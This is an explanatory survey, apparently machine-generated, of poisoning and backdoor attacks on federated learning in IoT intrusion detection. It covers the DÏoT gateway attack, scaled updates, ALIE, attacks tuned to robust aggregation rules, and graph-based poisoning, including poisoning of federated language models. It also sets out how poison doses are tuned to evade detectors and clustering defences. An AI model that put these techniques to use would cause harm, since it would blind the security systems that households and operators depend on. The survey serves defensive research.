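# Compromised IoT devices in edge federated learning

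## How federated learning works on edge devices

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server combines these changes into a shared model and returns it to the devices. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term. The researchers, working at Google, had phones in mind, because photos and typed messages are useful for training but people have good reason not to upload them.

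Edge federated learning trains models on devices near the source of the data, such as sensors, cameras, smart plugs and the routers they connect through. Many of these internet-of-things (IoT) devices have weak security. A compromised device can keep taking part in training like any other device, and the server combines its contribution with the others and sends the result to all participants. The harm this causes depends on how the training process is set up, especially who trains, who averages the contributions and what each party can see.

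### A fleet of home gateways

*DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018), a system for detecting infected household devices, serves as an example throughout. It puts a security gateway in each home, which acts as the WiFi router and monitors the traffic of every device behind it, because most of the devices lack the memory, computing power and energy to monitor themselves. The gateway turns each packet into a symbol based on seven features, such as its direction, length and protocol. A small neural network then estimates the probability of that symbol given the previous twenty. A packet with a probability below 0.01 counts as anomalous, and the gateway raises an alarm when more than half the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous.

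Each type of device gets its own model, because a smart plug and a camera have little traffic in common. In a week-long trial with 14 devices in real homes, the system raised no false alarms. It also flagged 95.6% of the attack windows that researchers recorded from devices infected with Mirai, a well-known IoT malware.

Gateways train such a model jointly because one home may not produce enough traffic to learn from quickly. A plug that someone switches twice a day, for example, produces very little. For one pair of smart plugs, the model needed almost 25 hours of recorded traffic before its false alarms disappeared. Ten gateways training together need to supply only about two and a half hours each. Training centrally on pooled raw traffic gave a slightly higher detection rate, 95.60% compared with 94.07% for fifteen federated gateways. But traffic records can reveal when people are at home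 and what they do there, and federated training keeps those records in the house.

In this example, the gateway is the client, meaning the party that trains the model and sends an update. IoT devices with enough computing power can be clients themselves.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template with five steps, which for the gateways looks like this:

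1. The server selects some of the gateways that are currently available.
2. Each selected gateway downloads the current global model and the training instructions.
3. Each one trains the model further on the traffic it has recorded.
4. The gateways send their updates, and the server combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts from the result.

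Federated learning systems vary widely in scale. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones, in which tens of thousands of phones may report themselves ready in a given time window and the server typically picks a few hundred. A phone reports only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server ignores phones that answer too late and abandons the round if too few answer. Avent and colleagues put a typical phone application at 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The DÏoT experiments, by contrast, used three rounds and at most fifteen gateways. One phone among hundreds of millions may contribute once or never, but an attacker who controls a gateway in a small fleet can contribute repeatedly.

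Phones and DÏoT also differ in how they put a new model into use. On phones, as Avent and colleagues explain, half-trained models never serve the user. Engineers first test a finished model and release it in stages, so that they can withdraw a bad one. In DÏoT's training cycle, the gateways use the new global model for detection without a trial release, so whatever the averaged model contains is in use in every home by the next round.

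### Federated averaging

The standard combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the founding paper. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write it in terms of updates. With the founding paper's symbols it reads:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$$

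Here $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, written as a list of parameters. $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round, and $k$ is any one of them. After local training, client $k$ holds the model $w_{t+1}^{k}$, and its update $\Delta_k$ is that model minus $w_t$. $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. The fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the rule is a weighted average of the clients' models.

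Suppose three gateways train a shared model on 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 packets, and one of the model's parameters starts at 0.500. Training raises the parameter by 0.10 on the first gateway and by 0.04 on the second, and lowers it by 0.20 on the third. The server weights each change by that gateway's share of the data, so the parameter rises by 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.052. All three gateways then receive the new value of 0.552, including the third, where training had lowered it. The server does the same calculation for every parameter, and one of the small image models in the founding paper had about 1.7 million.

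Local training is ordinary gradient descent. The client takes a small batch of examples, computes how the prediction error changes with each parameter, and moves all the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the error. A client $k$ that holds $n_k$ examples and makes $E$ passes over them in batches of $B$ takes $E\,n_k/B$ steps before it sends anything. In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, each client had 600 images and made five passes in batches of 10, so it took 300 steps per round. The shared model reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds, compared with 626 rounds when each client took only one step per round.

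Each round of federated learning begins with the devices receiving the same global model. This common starting point matters because averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models and found that the result performed badly when the models had started from different random parameters, but had a lower error than either model when they had started from the same ones.

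The formula includes no check on whether an update is plausible. The server accepts each $\Delta_k$ as sent, and it must also rely on the client to report $n_k$, because it has no data to count. Practical systems have stayed close to this rule. Chen and colleagues list fourteen federated-learning platforms from industry and universities. All fourteen offer FedAvg, and the list shows no security guarantee for eleven of them.

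### Three layouts

In the setup described so far, one server communicates directly with every client. A server in the cloud can reach millions of clients, but the connection is slow and unpredictable. A server at the edge, such as one at a mobile base station, responds quickly but reaches only nearby clients. *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combines the two. Clients take $\kappa_1$ local training steps, then each edge server averages its clients' models and returns the result to them. After $\kappa_2$ such edge rounds, the cloud averages the edge servers' models and sends the resulting global model to all clients. If $\kappa_1$ is 6 and $\kappa_2$ is 10, clients receive a model from their edge server every 6 steps and from the cloud every 60.

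Both levels use the FedAvg weights. For edge server $\ell$ with client set $C^\ell$, and for the cloud above it,

$$w^{\ell} = \sum_{i \in C^\ell} \frac{n_i}{n^\ell}\, w_i, \qquad w = \sum_{\ell} \frac{n^\ell}{n}\, w^\ell$$

where $n^\ell$ is the amount of data under edge server $\ell$ and $n$ is now the amount in the whole system. Putting the first expression into the second cancels $n^\ell$, so at a cloud round each client again counts for $n_i/n$, exactly as it would with a single server. Between cloud rounds, though, the clients of one edge server share a model that the rest of the system does not have. Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024), in *SHFL*, use the same three levels with IoT devices as the clients at the bottom.

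The third layout has no server. Each node trains, exchanges its model with a few neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own. There is no global model at any given moment, but the local models can gradually converge on a common one. Avent and colleagues reserve the word "federated" for systems with a coordinating server and call this layout fully decentralised learning; others call it decentralised federated learning.

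| Layout | Who averages | Who receives one client's update | What comes back to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and one server | The server | The server | The global model |
| Clients, edge servers, cloud | Edge servers, then the cloud | Its edge server; the cloud gets only edge averages | The edge server's average, and from time to time the global model |
| Peer to peer | Every node | Its neighbours | The neighbours' models |

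### Why honest updates differ

Gateways record different mixes of traffic, so honest updates differ from one another and a strange one is harder to spot. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample comes from the same source in the same proportions, and the data in federated learning is typically non-IID. According to the founding paper, the error that a client measures on its own data can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error over all clients.

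Avent and colleagues sort the differences between clients by what varies. Their categories also apply to home networks, where the same model of camera may send different packets in two homes because one has a slower connection. One household may own only smart plugs and another a dozen cameras. A burst of video traffic at noon may be normal in a home where someone checks on a pet from the office, and a warning sign in a home where nobody does. The amount of data also differs, and all of this shifts over time with holidays, new devices and firmware updates. DÏoT uses a separate model for each device type, which removes some of this variation but not the part that comes from how people live.

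Researchers usually produce non-IID data artificially. McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by label and divided it so that most clients had examples of only two digits. The same training set-up then needed 229 rounds, compared with 20 on evenly mixed data. According to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026), a common method today is to draw each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. A small value of the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ gives clients very lopsided data, and a large value gives them nearly uniform data. Such splits vary only the labels, and Avent and colleagues considered how real clients differ to be an open question. Results on artificial splits may therefore carry over imperfectly to a real fleet of gateways.

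Honest clients therefore send different updates, which is important for security. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) note in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that local models tend to overfit their small datasets, drift away from the global model and perform poorly by themselves, and that their parameters differ considerably. Averaging them produces a good model. A server that discarded every unusual update would exclude households whose traffic is unusual but legitimate. Dang and colleagues point out that when data is strongly skewed, honest updates can look like outliers, which makes a malicious one harder to pick out.

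### Two ways to poison a model, and two aims

An attacker can corrupt the shared model during training by tampering with a client's training data or with the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, and the client computes its update from them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update before it leaves the client, so it may not match what training on any dataset would produce.

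Data poisoning always ends in an altered update, so model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly more powerful but knew of no proof. They also noted that many more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning than to model poisoning.

Attacks can differ in aim even when they use the same method. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. Papers often call it "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything. On the gateways, such an attack might make the model flag normal traffic. Even a low false-alarm rate would soon lead residents to ignore the system or switch it off. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a rate of 0.67% would have meant about eight alarms a day in their 14-device trial.

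A backdoor makes the model err on inputs the attacker chooses without reducing its general accuracy. In an example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels cars with a racing stripe as birds but classifies other images correctly. A backdoored gateway model would accept traffic from one piece of malware as normal and still detect other malicious traffic. Routine accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor unless they happen to include the attacker's chosen inputs. The literature also calls backdoors targeted attacks, although a backdoor whose trigger appears in most inputs is in effect an untargeted attack.

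### Where the compromised device sits

What an attacker can do depends first on whether the compromised device is itself a client.

In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who compromises a device controls its training data, its training procedure and settings such as the number of training passes. The attacker can also change the trained parameters before submitting them, and can adapt all of this from round to round. This allows both data poisoning and model poisoning. The attacker does not control how the server combines updates or how honest clients train.

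A smart plug behind a gateway trains nothing and sends no update, but it produces traffic that an honest gateway records and learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) studies this case on DÏoT. Without an attacker, gateway $i$ trains the global model $G$ on its recorded data $D_i$. With a compromised device in the house, it trains on $D_i + D_A$, where $D_A$ is the traffic that the device injected. The gateway follows the protocol but still sends a poisoned update. An attacker who controls only the device is limited to data poisoning and has to get the injected traffic past the gateway's own detector. The researchers still consider this more practical than compromising the gateway, because gateways are much better secured than household devices.

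The assumption that the gateway is honest deserves some caution. Nguyen and colleagues also make it in the original DÏoT paper, and concede that a home network loses its protection if the gateway is compromised. Dang and colleagues count gateways among the exposed points of such systems, and say they attract attackers because they can gather the contributions of several devices. Since the gateway is a client in the federated system, an attacker who controls it can do anything a compromised client can.

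### What each party can see

The server receives each client's update as a list of numbers, but it never receives the traffic used to compute the update and cannot observe the training. FedAvg does not check that a client trained on real data, or trained at all. When edge servers are used, the cloud receives one average for each group of clients. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides even the individual updates and shows the server only their sum.

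An honest client has access only to its own data and the global model it gets back. It cannot determine which other clients took part or, with a central server, observe their updates. If the returned model performs worse on the client's traffic than the last one, the cause may be an attack or a difference in how that round's other households use their devices. A gateway with a compromised plug behind it can observe the injected traffic, but that traffic is unlabeled and mixed with thousands of ordinary packets.

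The server's operator and the owners of honest devices can all be unaware of an attack while every part of the system runs as designed. The attacker can check whether the attack has worked, because a compromised client receives the same global model as every other client and only its controller knows which inputs to try.

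## When compromised devices feed poisoned data to an honest gateway

The clearest demonstration that a household device can backdoor the shared model through an honest gateway came in 2020, when Nguyen and two other DÏoT designers worked with Phillip Rieger to attack the system. They did not alter the gateways, the server (which they call the aggregator) or the averaging rule.

DÏoT is vulnerable to poisoned data because its gateways train on traffic that nobody has labeled as normal or malicious. A gateway needs about half an hour of traffic to identify a new device's type, then trains on whatever the device sends. In the original DÏoT paper, Nguyen and colleagues defended this design by assuming that devices leave the factory clean, so gateways can learn what normal traffic looks like while attackers are still looking for a weakness. But gateways also retrain regularly, and the researchers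 conceded that an attacker who had taken over a device unnoticed could try to corrupt the model during retraining. They pointed to existing techniques for filtering out unusual training data locally.

The 2020 attack evades the gateway's detector by mixing a modest amount of attack traffic with normal packets. The detector raises an alarm only when most packets in a window are improbable, so it misses the attack, and the gateway keeps the whole window as training data. In the next round, the model learns such packets as part of the device's normal behavior and gives them a higher probability. The gateway sends its update to the aggregator, and the averaged model spreads the change to every home with the same type of device. When malware later produces that traffic in bulk, the detector accepts it. The attack needs no separate trigger because the malicious traffic is what the model has been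 trained to misclassify.

### How much poison, and in how many homes

Nguyen and colleagues describe the attack with two ratios. With $D_i$ again standing for a gateway's normal traffic, here from one type of device, and $D_A$ for the injected traffic, they are

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{|D_A|}{|D_i|}, \qquad \text{PMR} = \frac{m}{n}$$

The poisoned data rate (PDR) is the ratio of attack traffic to normal traffic at one gateway. A PDR of 35% means 35 attack packets for every 100 normal ones, or about 26% of the total. The poisoned model rate (PMR) is the share of gateways with at least one compromised device, $m$ out of $n$, which the researchers assume stays below one half.

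Suppose 100 gateways each record 3,000 normal packets, and 20 of them also record 1,050 attack packets. Attack traffic then makes up only 6.5% of the fleet's training data. But if the gateways include the injected packets in their sample counts, those packets also raise the 20 affected gateways' combined weight in FedAvg from 20% to about 25%.

The researchers took normal traffic from recordings of 18 devices in a smart home and another 28 that a different group had monitored in an office for 20 days. The attack traffic came from five devices infected with Mirai and covered 13 kinds of behaviour, including infection, scanning and several types of flooding. The researchers sorted the normal recordings into 24 device types and simulated the gateways on a server, giving each about 3,000 packets. They measured backdoor accuracy (the share of malicious samples that the model classified as normal)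 and main-task accuracy (the share of normal samples that it classified as normal).

The main experiment simulated 100 gateways, each monitoring a weather station. With a poisoned data rate of 35% and compromised devices behind 20 of the gateways, Nguyen and colleagues reached a backdoor accuracy of 100%. Main-task accuracy was also 100%, so no extra false alarms would have made residents suspicious. Backdoor accuracy was below 100% only when 5% or fewer of the gateways had a compromised device.

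These figures come from spliced recordings. The five infected devices were two cameras, two smart plugs and a router, so the weather station's "attack traffic" came from other hardware. The 46 devices covered 24 types, or only about two devices per type, and the hundred simulated homes shared their recordings, so they differed less from one another than real homes would.

### Two limits on the dose

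Too much attack traffic sets off the gateway's own detector. Nguyen and colleagues measured the limit by increasing the malicious data in each of 7,688 traffic windows from five device types until the detector reacted. On average, this happened at a malicious data rate of 36.7% (±6.5 points). By their definition of the rate, that is about 67 of the 250 packets in a window, far fewer than the 125 expected from the alarm rule.

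A likely reason is that attack packets also make the packets that follow them look suspicious, because the model judges each packet by the twenty before it. The DÏoT paper includes a recording from an infected plug in which a normal packet directly follows two malicious ones. The model gave that normal packet a probability of less than one in a million.

The main experiment's 35% rate is just below this average limit. Given the spread around that average, the detector would have flagged a good part of the windows at that rate, and a gateway leaves flagged traffic out of its training data. The researchers measured the injection limit and the backdoor in separate experiments, so it is unclear how effective an attack at 35% would remain over several rounds with the detector running.

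An aggregator that compares the models it receives also limits how much attack traffic an attacker can use, because a model trained on more of it lies further from the honest ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 100 gateways, 25 of them poisoned. The aggregator split the models into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a fixed number of groups by distance, and discarded the smaller group. This removed the poisoned models at a data rate of 30% but missed them at 20%, and the backdoor then reached 100% after three rounds. They conclude that an attacker can safely use rates above 10% and up to 20%.

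The often-quoted 35% therefore applies only to an aggregator that does no such check. For a defended system, the 20% result is more worrying, although it took 25 affected gateways out of 100. Clustering may also do worse in practice than in this test, because honest models from real homes would vary more than models trained on the same few devices.

### Clipping and noise

The researchers also tried a defence that does not sort the models. The aggregator shrinks any update above a fixed size, then adds random noise to the averaged parameters, which is meant to mask a minority's contributions. They based the size limit on the updates of honest gateways and tested noise with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 0.0075. The backdoor still reached 100% after four rounds when the data rate was at least 20%.

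At the highest noise level, main-task accuracy fell to 94.2%, meaning the detector rejected 5.8% of normal samples. In the DÏoT trial, a rate of 0.67% would have meant eight false alarms a day. If the two rates are comparable, residents would get about seventy a day. That many false alarms would make the detector nearly useless to them, and the noise did not remove the backdoor.

*FLAME* (2021), a later defence from some of the same researchers, combines clustering, clipping and noise. They tested it on the same kind of detector with Mirai traffic. With 40 of 100 clients malicious, noise alone cut backdoor accuracy to 3.5%, but the amount needed also cut main-task accuracy to 66.7%. After clustering and clipping, an eighth of that noise removed the backdoor completely and left main-task accuracy at 100%.

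In another test, the malicious clients varied their data rates between 5% and 20% to blend in. Clustering alone caught none of them, and the backdoor stayed at 100%, much as in 2020. The full combination reduced it to zero. The 2020 conclusion that existing defences fail therefore holds for clustering or noise used separately, but not for the two together. The attacker in these later tests controlled the clients themselves. That is a stronger position than controlling a plug behind an honest gateway, so the defence should in principle also work against a compromised plug.

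### Has anyone repeated it on newer detectors?

The closest match is *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025), which studies a centrally trained detector. An attacker controls one of nine IoT devices and contributes only traffic that is correctly labelled "benign". The detector computes 115 packet-flow statistics and trains on both normal and malicious examples, with the malicious ones coming from a trusted source. The attacker adds a distinctive burst of packets to the device's ordinary traffic. The model learns to associate that pattern with harmless behaviour, so malicious traffic containing it later passes as benign.

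With 2% of the training data poisoned, 95% of wiretapping traffic got through, as did 92% of fuzzing, in which an attacker probes a device with random input, but only 39% of Mirai traffic did. Chathoth and Lee suspect that the Mirai dataset was too small and that each device contributed too few packets. The 2020 attack worked perfectly on Mirai, but it trained the model on the malware's own traffic, whereas this one relies on an added trigger. Chathoth and Lee also trained their model centrally, so no updates from honest gateways diluted the poison, and their 2% is not comparable with a poisoned data rate at a single gateway.

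Most recent work on federated detectors assumes that the attacker controls the client. *FLIFRA* (Anley, Genovese and colleagues, 2025) ran tests on three intrusion datasets, with at least 100 clients per round and unevenly distributed data. It measured performance by F1 score, which falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. As the share of poisoned clients rose from 10% to 40%, the F1 score under plain FedAvg dropped by eight to nine points on each dataset, for example from 92.0 to 82.7 on traffic from a simulated IoT network. This is a substantial loss of general performance, but the scores do not show how well a particular backdoor worked.

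Other federated tests also give the attacker abilities that a household device lacks. *PenTiDef* (2026) simulates a backdoor by changing the labels of training samples whose average value exceeds a threshold. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) manipulates the updates, at a fixed attack rate of 50%. A smart plug cannot relabel the gateway's data or alter its update, and a DÏoT gateway has no benign-or-malicious labels to change.

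Experiments with flipped labels have produced very different results. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, had one of three clients flip 60% of its labels. The shared model remained stable, but the attacking client's own detection accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, a drop they propose using as a warning sign. Their server combines decision trees into one large collection instead of averaging parameters, so the stability may not carry over to FedAvg. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) reports that flipping 1% of labels in one network dataset cut accuracy to about 4%, which any operator would notice. Altering the input features of 1% of the data was much harder to notice, because accuracy was about 96% even though the attack's success rate was also about 96%.

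Overall accuracy can also hide an attack. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (Famera, Shukla and Bhunia, 2023) describes an earlier experiment using recorded traffic from Mirai and two other botnets. One of four clients relabelled as benign all its packets from port 23, the most common source port in the malicious traffic. Average test accuracy over ten runs was 70% with the attack and 69% without it. But individual poisoned runs ranged from 53% to 89%, and the paper does not separately report how well the model recognised malicious traffic from port 23. With so much variation, a backdoor confined to that traffic could easily go unnoticed.

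Poisoning can also teach a detector to raise false alarms. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (2023) considers malicious clients that label normal IoT traffic as an attack.

None of these studies combines a compromised device, an honest gateway and averaged updates, so the full 2020 result appears not to have been repeated on a newer detector. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) likewise describes systematic tests of poisoning in IoT intrusion detectors as limited. Chathoth and Lee's work does support the most important part of the 2020 result, that traffic from one device can plant a backdoor without any false label.

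### What the attacker must know

Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every operation and parameter of the detector but cannot change any of them. This gives the attacker a lot of knowledge, but it is not far-fetched, because the designers had published DÏoT's features and thresholds, and anyone who runs a participating gateway at home receives the global model. Chathoth and Lee's attacker succeeded with less knowledge, since it knew which traffic features the detector used but not the model's architecture or training settings.

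An attacker without full knowledge would mainly struggle to choose how much poisoned data to inject. The local detector's limit varied by several percentage points, and the clustering test began rejecting models somewhere between 20% and 30%. An attacker who injects too much sets off the local detector or gets the gateway's model rejected.

The attacker must also take over a device without the gateway noticing, and the 2020 experiments start after that has happened. In the DÏoT paper, the detector recognised every recorded attempt to prepare a device for Mirai, and needed only 223 of the roughly 900 packets that the malware sends before it uploads itself. A Mirai infection over a monitored network would normally raise an alarm before any poisoning could begin. The attacker would need another way in, such as connecting a device of their own, which the 2020 threat model allows, or infecting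 one before the gateway has a working model. The detector was much worse at finding malware that was already installed and waiting for orders, catching it in only a third of cases and after more than an hour on average.

### Traffic that the gateway presumes clean

The assumption that the gateway's training traffic is clean is harder to defend than the one about the attacker's knowledge, and recent systems still rely on it. *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks* (2026) describes a real network of nine sensor nodes whose shared model is first trained on one hour of traffic assumed to be normal. The routers then continue training on their own data. Traffic from a supervised hour in a laboratory may well be clean, but nobody can guarantee that for months of retraining in people's homes.

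Retraining is necessary because normal behaviour changes, but an attacker can disguise poisoned data as those changes. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes this problem in greenhouses and similar farms, where the anomaly detector retrains on recent readings to keep up with plant growth and the seasons. An attacker who introduces small, slowly growing deviations can, after some weeks, get the detector to accept clearly abnormal conditions. This is the 2020 mechanism applied to sensor readings instead of network packets.

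DÏoT's handling of firmware updates has a similar weakness. When many gateways report alarms for the same type of device within a short time, the central service can conclude that the manufacturer has changed the software, cancel the alarms and have the gateways learn the new behaviour. A fast-spreading infection would produce much the same pattern of alarms. To guard against this, the designers suggested that a human expert confirm such decisions, which they considered a small burden because firmware updates are rare.

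It is less clear how long a backdoor survives further training. Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, argue that methods for learning new behaviour without forgetting the old can preserve the backdoor. Some of these methods retrain on stored samples, including poisoned ones, while others protect the parameters that mattered for past tasks. In their experiments on a centrally trained detector, poisoning 20% of the normal training samples reduced the F1 score to about 0.7 on data with the trigger, while the unpoisoned model scored 0.94 on clean data. The experiments varied the amount of poison but did not track the backdoor over successive updates. They also assumed an attacker who can monitor the training error on each sample, which a compromised plug behind a gateway cannot do.

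## When a compromised device sends a manipulated update

A compromised plug can only influence the traffic that an honest gateway learns from. An attacker who controls the client, whether a gateway or a device that trains locally, can send the server any values in its update.

The attacker still has to choose how far the update should depart from an honest one. Suppose the compromised clients together hold a share $a$ of the weight in FedAvg, and each sends a value for some parameter that differs by $\delta$ from the honest average. The combined value then moves by

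$$a\,\delta$$

A large $\delta$ can change the model in a single round, but the update stands out when compared with the others. A small $\delta$ makes the update look ordinary, but averaging shrinks its effect and honest clients counteract it in the next round. Controlling more devices or overstating the amount of data raises $a$.

### Scaled updates

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how far a large change can go. Their aim was for one client to replace the global model $w_t$ with a backdoored model $X$ in one round. Training on backdoor examples is not enough for this, because averaging cancels most of the change and later rounds erase the rest. The client has to enlarge its change by one over its weight in the average:

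$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{a}\,(X - w_t)$$

When the server multiplies this update by $a$, the enlargement cancels out, leaving the full change $X - w_t$ plus the honest clients' contributions.

In the earlier example of three gateways, the third held a tenth of the data. Suppose an attacker controls it and wants to lower the shared parameter from 0.500 to 0.300. Because the average weights each change by the gateway's share of the data, sending −0.20 would lower the parameter by only 0.02. To lower it by 0.20, the gateway has to send −2.00, while the largest honest change is 0.10. The two honest gateways still raise the parameter by 0.072 between them, so all three gateways receive 0.372 instead of the 0.300 the attacker wanted.

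Late in training this interference mostly disappears, because honest updates then reflect the quirks of each client's data and largely cancel out. Backdoors that the researchers planted in very early rounds soon vanished, while those planted close to convergence tended to last.

In one set of experiments, each update counted for about a hundredth of the combined update, so the attacker scaled its update by 100. One scaled update in one round gave the global model a backdoor accuracy of almost 100%, which then declined gradually, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. The same backdoor training failed without scaling. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients in an image task worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

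The attacker does not need to know the exact weight. Smaller factors also produced high backdoor accuracy, and the attacker can raise the factor from round to round until the backdoor works. If several compromised clients take part in the same round, the attacker can divide the change among them so that each update differs less from the honest ones.

Scaling lengthens an update in proportion, which makes it easy to notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore also trained backdoored models with a penalty for looking unusual, assuming that the attacker knows how the server measures this. Some backdoors were easier to hide than others. In a word-prediction task, making the model finish a phrase containing a less common word required an update of length 27, compared with 90 for making it finish a common phrase with a rare word.

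Plain FedAvg and secure aggregation would accept even an undisguised manipulated update. But a server that inspects individual updates can cap their norm, so later attacks have mostly tried to do damage with updates of ordinary norm.

### Shifts within the honest spread

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) observed that the defences of the time looked for large changes. Honest clients' values for a parameter scatter around an average, with a spread measured by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If the compromised clients all send a value slightly to one side of that average, some honest values will be further from the average than theirs. The attack, usually called ALIE, shifts every parameter in this way, round after round.

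The researchers first applied such shifts to every participant to measure their effect. A small classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, reached 59.6% accuracy without interference. A shift of half a standard deviation cut this to 28.4%, and a shift of a full standard deviation cut it to 20.9%. The full shift had less effect on a model for handwritten digits, whose accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4%. The researchers attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, on which participants' updates differ more and so leave more room for manipulation.

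A minority of attackers achieves less, because averaging dilutes the shift. With 12 of 51 participants compromised and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations, which barely affected the digit model. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of participants compromised and a shift of one standard deviation, the model lost 28% of its normal accuracy under plain averaging and up to 66% under rules designed to resist manipulation. Such rules favour values near the centre, and a tight cluster of identical manipulated values can look more central than many honest ones.

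The same method can plant a backdoor, but making the change less conspicuous can weaken it. The researchers limited the change to a fifth of a standard deviation and used a small pattern of bright pixels as the trigger. The digit model misclassified practically every image with the pattern under three robust rules, but 37% under plain averaging. The CIFAR-10 model learned no backdoor under plain averaging. When the researchers allowed a larger change, the backdoor in the digit model reached 100% under plain averaging too.

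*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a related attack in which compromised clients estimate the direction of the honest update and send an update in the opposite direction. It concludes that harmful updates can still have plausible values, distances or directions.

An attacker using ALIE doesn't need access to honest clients. The attacker estimates the average and spread of clients' updates from the compromised clients' own data, which works if those clients are a representative sample. Baruch and colleagues assumed that all clients' data comes from the same distribution. Data from household gateways would vary more, which makes manipulated updates harder to detect, but an attacker with only a few compromised gateways in unusual homes could badly misjudge what the others send.

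### Attacks fitted to a known rule

An attacker who knows the server's rule for combining updates can exploit it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this for several rules that had been considered robust. The attack pushes each parameter in the opposite direction from honest training, as far as the rule allows.

Trimmed mean sorts the values that clients send for a parameter, drops the same number from the top and bottom, and averages the rest. If 20 of 100 clients are compromised and all send values just above the highest honest one, a server that drops 20 values at each end discards every manipulated value. But it also discards the 20 lowest honest values, so the average of the remaining 60 is too high. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the error is about 0.42 standard deviations. The attacker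 can cause this error in every round and for every parameter.

Krum, another target, selects the one model that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the others. The compromised clients submit nearly identical models that count as one another's neighbours, so Krum can select one of them even though it would move the global model in the wrong direction.

Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 20 of 100 devices compromised. Under Krum, a neural network for handwritten digits had an error rate of 11% without an attack, 75% when the attacker knew only the models on the compromised devices, and 77% when the attacker also knew every honest model. The extra knowledge mattered more under trimmed mean, where the error rate was 6% without an attack, 14% with partial knowledge and 23% with full knowledge. Random values from the same range as honest ones had almost no effect, so the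 damage came from the direction of the updates.

The researchers treated full knowledge as an upper bound, since an attacker in a real federation would rarely see everyone's data. An attacker is more likely to know the aggregation rule, because an operator may publish it for transparency. An attacker can also guess the rule, and attacks built for one rule carried over to others to varying degrees.

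A compromised client can still do damage when the system restricts what it can send. In federated ranking learning, clients rank the connections of a fixed random network by importance instead of sending parameter values, and the server adds up the rankings to decide which connections to keep. A client cannot scale a ranking, and fully reversing it may change nothing. But Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, found that some connections lie so close to the cut-off that a few rankings decide whether they stay. The researchers aimed the manipulated rankings at those connections. With 20% of clients malicious and no knowledge of honest rankings, the attack scored 53.23% on the paper's measure of damage, 3.7 times the score of earlier attacks.

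### Overheard updates

In *Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a malicious IoT device eavesdrops on the honest updates that neighbouring devices send by radio. It doesn't need their training data. The attacker uses a neural network called a graph auto-encoder to learn how the honest models relate to one another, then generates a model with similar relationships that increases the shared model's error.

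With five honest and two malicious devices, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 swung between 50% and 70% over 100 rounds. In a separate run with three malicious devices, the malicious models were closer to the global model than the honest ones were. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a server would struggle to detect the malicious models.

Researchers have also applied the method to language models. In *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker collects honest updates over several rounds. In *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) simulated seven participants, two of them malicious, that jointly adapted a small language model to sort news articles. Accuracy was about 92.0% without an attack and averaged 81.7% under this attack. ALIE reduced it only to 89.5%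 in the same test.

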